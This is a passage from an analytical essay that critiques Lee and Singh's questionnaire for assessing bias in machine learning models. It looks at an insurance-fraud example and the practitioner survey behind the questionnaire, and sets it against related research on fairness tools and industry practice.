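Lee and colleagues tested several methods on simulated loans, and none was best in every case. The method designed to value unseen outcomes reduced disparities when the repayment labels were biased, but ranked worst when an input was a biased proxy. They report little or no cost in profit in the main text, but in the appendix this method is consistently the least profitable. The training objective printed in the paper also counts refusing a good customer as a gain, the reverse of the definition above, so anyone reusing the method should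 check the code first.

The idea needs care when applied to fraud. A bank learns more by granting some extra loans, which applicants want, but an insurer has to investigate extra people, who would rather be left alone. If the insurer explores wherever its model is least certain, it could send investigators to the groups with the least data. Lee and colleagues recognise that selective surveillance can also create unequal uncertainty, but they focus on groups with too little data.

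A random sample taken at the same rate from every group seems fairer for an insurer, but it has to be large. In the example, a 10% sample of one group's 1,000 claims would miss all 20 frauds about one time in eight. The insurer has one advantage over the bank, because it can often go back and examine a claim it has already paid.

### Where the answers do not fit the questions

The developer gave the 2% fraud rate as a sign of representation bias, but the rate shows that fraud is rare, not that any group is under-represented. An insurer could have 100,000 claims from each religious group and still find fraud in only 2% of them. The low rate does make learning harder, especially within a small group, but collecting a more varied sample of customers would not raise it.

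Lee and Singh suggest oversampling, for instance with SMOTE, the "synthetic minority over-sampling technique", which creates artificial examples of a rare class, here fraud, by blending similar real ones. "Minority" refers to the rare class, not a social minority. The technique may help a model that would otherwise classify every claim as honest, but it does not correct wrong labels. In the example, tenfold oversampling would turn 8 urban and 2 rural frauds into 80 and 20. There would still be four times as many urban frauds as rural ones, and the 30 missed frauds would still be labeled honest.

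The developer's answer in Section E also doesn't match the question, because it describes kinds of fraud, while aggregation bias concerns differences between groups of people. The two overlap if, for example, the same warning sign indicates staged accidents in one group and nothing in another. The developer doesn't say whether this happens, so the team would still have to check.

Separate models may also detect fewer cases. Goldar and colleagues had only 148 laundering cases from Fremtind, alongside about 3,400 other claims that investigators had found suspicious. They measured the share of laundering cases that each model ranked in the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, then averaged the three shares, giving the most weight to the 4% cutoff. A random ranking would capture 4% of the laundering cases.

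| How the model treated suspicious claims | Laundering cases captured |
|---|---|
| Learned from laundering cases only | 53% |
| Learned laundering, fraud and unproven suspicion as separate classes | 58% |
| Merged all three into one class | 65% |

The model with separate classes did slightly better than the merged one in the final test period, when it had the most past cases to learn from. Separate classes may therefore work better once each kind of fraud has enough examples. These figures measure how well the models detect fraud, not whether a merged model treats groups equally.

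### Choosing between models A to G

To show how the answers could inform a decision, Lee and Singh plot seven hypothetical models, labelled A to G. The questionnaire's sections have the same letters, but the two sets are unrelated. The horizontal axis shows the value of true fraud identified, in millions of pounds. The vertical axis shows the false positive rate for minority religious groups, although the accompanying text refers to a minority "racial" group. A real team would have to decide which groups it means, since a model can perform well for racial minorities and badly for religious ones.

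Model D finds the most fraud but wrongly flags 35% of the minority's honest claims. Model A finds nearly as much and wrongly flags 30%, so a company might prefer it. The company can discard Model B without taking a view about fairness, because F and G are better on both measures. But choosing between A and D does require a view about fairness, because the company has to decide how much extra fraud detection would justify wrongly suspecting more honest people.

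The chart follows an earlier study of US mortgages. *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (Lee and Floridi, 2020) plotted the expected value of loans against the share of black applicants refused. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better on both measures than naive Bayes, a simpler method, and its refusal rate for black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower. A single decision tree allowed $15.6 million more lending than logistic regression, but its refusal rate for black applicants was 3.8 percentage points higher, so choosing between these two depended on the lender's values.

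The false positive rates in the fraud chart are implausibly high. In a group with 980 honest claims and 20 frauds, a 35% rate means 343 false alarms, so about 94% of the flagged claims would be honest even if the model caught every fraud. Fremtind considers it realistic to review between 2% and 6% of claims. The chart also omits the false positive rate for everyone else, so a reader cannot tell whether 30% reflects discrimination or a model that is equally bad for all groups.

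A company that drew such a chart from its own past claims would face the labelling problem again. If a new model correctly flagged all 20 rural frauds in the earlier example, 18 would count as false positives because only 2 were recorded as fraud. A model that found only those 2 would look better. Before comparing models this way, the company should investigate a random sample of the claims on which the models disagree.

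## What the practitioner survey shows

The fraud case depends on one developer's answers. Lee and Singh ran an anonymous online survey for a month over the New Year to learn what other practitioners thought of the questionnaire. They emailed people they knew, posted the link in data science groups on sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, and asked readers to pass it on. Of the 105 people who started, 78 completed at least one section and 29 finished.

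Respondents described their background, rated how important various qualities are in a bias assessment, judged whether the questionnaire had those qualities, and scored its ease of use. They received a link to the full questionnaire to read with their own work in mind. Lee and Singh write on their conference poster that they "trialed" the questionnaire with practitioners, which seems to imply that the practitioners did more than read it. Nobody measured whether the questionnaire found real biases in the respondents' models.

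Sixteen people described a model they had worked on, for uses including recruiting, sales forecasting, facial recognition and missed appointments. But 31% said they had never worked on a product for which a bias assessment would have been useful, so some may have had no relevant case in mind as they read.

### The ratings

The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The last two assume that 29 people judged the questionnaire.

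| Quality | Rated it very or extremely important | Agreed the questionnaire has it | People agreeing | 95% interval for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses unexpected issues | 90% | 86% | 25 | 69–95% |
| Improves understanding of model risk | 77% | 83% | 24 | 65–92% |
| Helps communication with non-technical people | 81% | 79% | 23 | 62–90% |
| Fits existing processes | 83% | 62% | 18 | 44–77% |
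| Points to possible mitigations | 78% | 59% | 17 | 41–74% |

The top three agreement rates differ by only one or two people, so their order means little. The drop to the last two is larger. The 59% agreement on mitigation is still respectable, because the questionnaire leaves mitigation to later steps. The result for existing processes is more worrying, because teams can easily skip a review that does not fit their routine. Still, only 14% disagreed that it would fit, and 24% were neutral.

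In the survey, 65% of respondents said their organisation would use the questionnaire and 35% said it would not. About half agreed that it was short and focused on high-risk points. Several people praised the breakdown into types of bias in their comments, and one wrote that the questions raised "points that wouldn't have occurred to me". A risk identification tool is meant to raise such points, but the respondent did not name them.

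### How many people are behind the percentages?

Lee and Singh do not give the number of answers behind each percentage, so the base of 29 is an inference. With 29 respondents, only about three in ten of the whole percentages from 0 to 100 are possible. All five agreement rates and the 24% and 14% above are among them, which would be unlikely if the true number were different.

The importance ratings can't come from 29 people, because no whole number out of 29 rounds to 77%. All of the ratings are possible with 78 respondents, and also with a few smaller numbers such as 69. Probably a larger group rated the qualities, and many of them left before judging the questionnaire. If so, it is a mistake to subtract one column from the other, because the columns describe different groups.

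Lee and Singh write that 11.5% "of the 105 respondents" disagreed that the questionnaire can diagnose unexpected issues, but the 105 appears to be a slip. Twelve of 105 people would be 11.4% and thirteen would be 12.4%, whereas three of 26 is 11.5%. A base of 26 also fits the 65% who expected their organisation to use the questionnaire and the half who found it short. Perhaps three of the 29 skipped some questions.

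This doesn't settle everything, because 86% agreed on the same point, and no whole number of people out of 26 rounds to 86%. Both figures could come from a single group of 78, with 67 people agreeing and 9 disagreeing, and the interval for the 86% would then narrow to about 76–92%. But all 78 would have had to stay until they had judged the questionnaire, and 49 of them would then have had to quit before the end. That seems less likely than confusion about how many respondents each percentage is based on. Readers who need the exact counts can check the summary statistics in the paper's supplementary materials.

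The intervals allow only for chance, as if the respondents were a random sample of practitioners. They were volunteers, some of them the researchers' own contacts, and most people who started did not finish. If 25 people agreed, the rate among all 105 would be 24% if every dropout had disagreed and 96% if every dropout had agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the 86% depends on who finished.

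### Ease of use

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a standard survey of ten statements, five favourable and five critical, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A favourable statement contributes its rating minus 1, and a critical one contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. This score is not a percentage, and someone who chooses the middle option throughout scores 50.

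The questionnaire's average SUS score was 65.3, with a standard deviation of 17.9. Lee and Singh compare this with benchmarks from *Determining what individual SUS scores mean* (Bangor, Kortum and Miller, 2009), which drew on about 1,000 SUS surveys. Products that people called "OK" averaged 50.9 in those surveys, and "good" ones averaged 71.4. If 29 people scored the questionnaire, the 95% interval for its average is about 58 to 72, so it is better than "OK" and may be "good". If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one respondent in five rated it below the "OK" average.

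Most studies that use the System Usability Scale (SUS) concern software that people have just used. Readers can judge fairly well whether a document is unnecessarily complex, but they can hardly say whether they felt confident using something they have only read. On another SUS statement, 59% agreed that they would like to use the questionnaire frequently. That statement is a poor fit for a review that a team might complete two or three times in a project.

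### Objections and replies

Three respondents wanted a scoring system. One sceptic liked the questionnaire but doubted that colleagues, who built models quickly and thought in numbers, would ever agree on a qualitative outcome. Lee and Singh left out a score because analysis has to come first. That reason is sound, but it will not make those colleagues more patient. A manager could help by explaining at the start that each "yes" leads to a measurement in the next step, such as a comparison of error rates.

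Other respondents found the questionnaire too long. One wanted ten bullet points, and another preferred to correct the model's outputs because that was simpler. Lee and Singh answer both with the "solutionism trap", a term from Selbst and colleagues for the failure to see that the best solution may not involve technology. This answers the second person well, because adjusting a fraud model's outputs, for instance, would not help a claim handler understand customers who speak poor English. But the first person asked only for a shorter document. Lee and Singh never show that the questionnaire needs its length, and they could have tested a short version against the full one.

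Some respondents thought bias was irrelevant because they used no personal data, and one of them gave the example of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Lee and Singh reply that researchers have predicted writers' nationality from their handwriting, so a model trained on such images could be biased. A simpler argument is that Americans wrote the digits in MNIST, while many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke and put a bar through a 7. A model trained on MNIST may therefore misread Europeans' digits more often, even though it has no names and cannot infer anyone's nationality. These errors could do harm on a cheque or a medical form, but probably not in a student's practice exercise.

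A few respondents asked for more examples and for language specific to their field. Lee and Singh agree, and present the questionnaire as a starting point for others to adapt, with versions for particular fields listed as future work. Some respondents also wanted technical advice on finding and fixing bias, as QuantumBlack's practitioners had in 2019. Two said their organisations put no resources into the issue, which redesigning the questions would not change.

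Lee and Singh acknowledge that their respondents' existing interest in bias is a problem. They targeted people with experience of the subject, and those who did not drop out were probably the most committed. They argue that only practitioners concerned about discrimination would reasonably use the questionnaire, so those practitioners' opinions are the relevant ones. That may be true when its use is voluntary, but if a company makes it compulsory, people who see no connection between bias and their work will have to complete it too. Those people also have the most to gain from a tool for finding unexpected problems, and the survey provides little evidence about whether the questionnaire would change their minds.

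### Opinions of a tool and its effects

Surveys like this one are normal in the field. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools for ethical AI development. Their sample did not include Lee and Singh's questionnaire. Most of the evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability, meaning how easily the intended users can put a tool into practice. Few considered effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which one can show that using the tool causes a desired outcome in a given setting.

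By this definition, the SUS score is evidence of usability. The 86% is harder to classify. It concerns what the questionnaire can achieve as well as how easy it is to use, but it reflects people's expectations, not an observed effect. Demonstrating effectiveness would require evidence that teams with the questionnaire find biases they would otherwise miss, and ideally that their models then lead to better outcomes for people.

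The 65% who expected their organisation to use the questionnaire were also making a prediction, and people who support fairness work do not always carry it out, as Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*. They held workshops in which volunteers from teams at technology companies planned how to compare a system's performance across groups. At the end of the first session, which lasted 90 minutes, they encouraged the participants to continue on their own. Seven teams returned for a second session two to six weeks later, and none had discussed the plan in between.

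Testing a tool's effect is difficult but possible. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), 30 practitioners each worked on a machine learning task while interviewers asked about their choices. Some already knew one of two fairness toolkits. The others did a first task without a toolkit, took a tutorial and then did a second task. The researchers could therefore compare people with and without toolkit experience, and the same people before and after the tutorial. The toolkits increased the use of fairness tests and correction methods, but they did not lead people to think more about wider harms, such as whether anyone should build the model at all. Some participants treated a good test result as sufficient, a side effect that a usability survey would probably have missed. The study was small and relied on what participants told the interviewers,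 but its design would suit a test of the questionnaire.

In a stricter trial, everyone could review the same project with several biases hidden in it. Half the participants would get the questionnaire and the other half only a page defining the six types of bias, because any benefit might otherwise come from the definitions alone. The researchers would count the hidden biases each person found and also the false alarms, since someone who answered "yes" throughout would find everything. If half the people without the questionnaire and three quarters of those with it would notice a particular bias, the trial would need about 58 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is four times as many people as finished Lee and Singh's survey, and each would need hours instead of minutes.

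### How practitioners look for bias now

Practice has changed since the survey. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never tested for fairness, and some believed that their work raised no ethical issues, much like the survey respondents who used no personal data. Since 2023, many practitioners have reported established in-house procedures, and some teams now consider bias while they are still defining the problem. Respondents today might be less likely to call the subject irrelevant and more likely to ask what the questionnaire adds to their existing procedures.

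Studies of regulated fields such as finance and health care found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but seldom assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025), a survey of AI practitioners, most respondents thought that diversity and inclusion help to reduce bias, but their organisations applied them inconsistently. Interviewees in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) defined fairness in different ways, and the study recommends training that warns against confusing fairness with accuracy. That confusion would make section F of Lee and Singh's questionnaire, on evaluation, hard to answer well, because someone who thinks an accurate model is a fair one has no reason to answer "yes".

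De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, asked a question much closer to Lee and Singh's: what makes practitioners suspect that a project may be biased? They interviewed or surveyed 25 professionals from four AI projects at one Brazilian software company, and also followed internal discussions and read project documents. They identified six warning signs, which they call "bias smells" after the "code smells" that hint at poor software design. Most of them resemble something in the questionnaire:

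| Warning sign | Example | Closest part of the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified context | Training only on images with a plain background | C, unrepresentative data |
| Imbalanced data | A model with 90% accuracy gets one entire category wrong | C.5, small subgroups |
| Unsuitable metrics | The team relies on overall accuracy | F |
| Ad hoc testing | The team postpones fairness tests or never plans them | F, in part |
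| Little attention to users' diversity | An engineer labels data according to personal perception | B and C.2 |
| A homogeneous team | Nobody on the team belongs to the groups most likely to suffer | None |

The overlap is some evidence that the questionnaire covers things practitioners notice in real projects. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the interviewers read out a list of bias types, including historical and training bias, and asked about each. The second row also needs careful reading because a category that a model predicts, such as fraud, is not always a group of people.

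The last row shows that none of the questionnaire's seven sections covers who is on the team. This omission matters because the team's makeup affects how well it can answer the questions, as the misread Twitter posts from Chicago showed. An organisation could add a question about which affected groups had no part in designing or testing the model.

Lee and Singh's complaint that fairness tests do not explain the unfairness they find is still relevant, at least in medical research. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* covers 467 studies, in which researchers detected bias in algorithms mainly by comparing fairness metrics. In most of the studies that went on to reduce bias, its causes remained unclear, largely because the researchers had not analysed the context enough. Another 200 studies identified bias without offering any remedy. A tool that looks for causes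 is therefore still needed, whether or not this questionnaire is the right one.

### Citations and use

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 17 citations of the questionnaire paper in a record from May 2026, a modest number for five years. One citing paper, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), is partly a self-citation because Lee and Singh wrote it with Wesley Deng and others. Deng also led the 2026 review, which cites the questionnaire too. Citations show that researchers know of a tool, but companies can use one without publishing anything about it.

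No published study appears to show anyone other than Lee and Singh using the questionnaire on a real project or testing whether it works. Such tests are rare for tools of this kind. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* presents a comparable medical tool, also with guiding questions for each phase of a model's life, from its definition to its use. It goes one step further by piloting the questions on models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The pilot cannot prove that the questions improve models, but it shows what happens when people apply them to several real ones.

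Organisations that use Lee and Singh's questionnaire could collect better evidence by recording, for every "yes", whether the later analysis confirmed a problem. When a bias came to light another way, such as through a customer complaint, they could check whether the questionnaire had flagged it. After a dozen projects, they would have a rough idea of how often it raises a false alarm or misses a bias.
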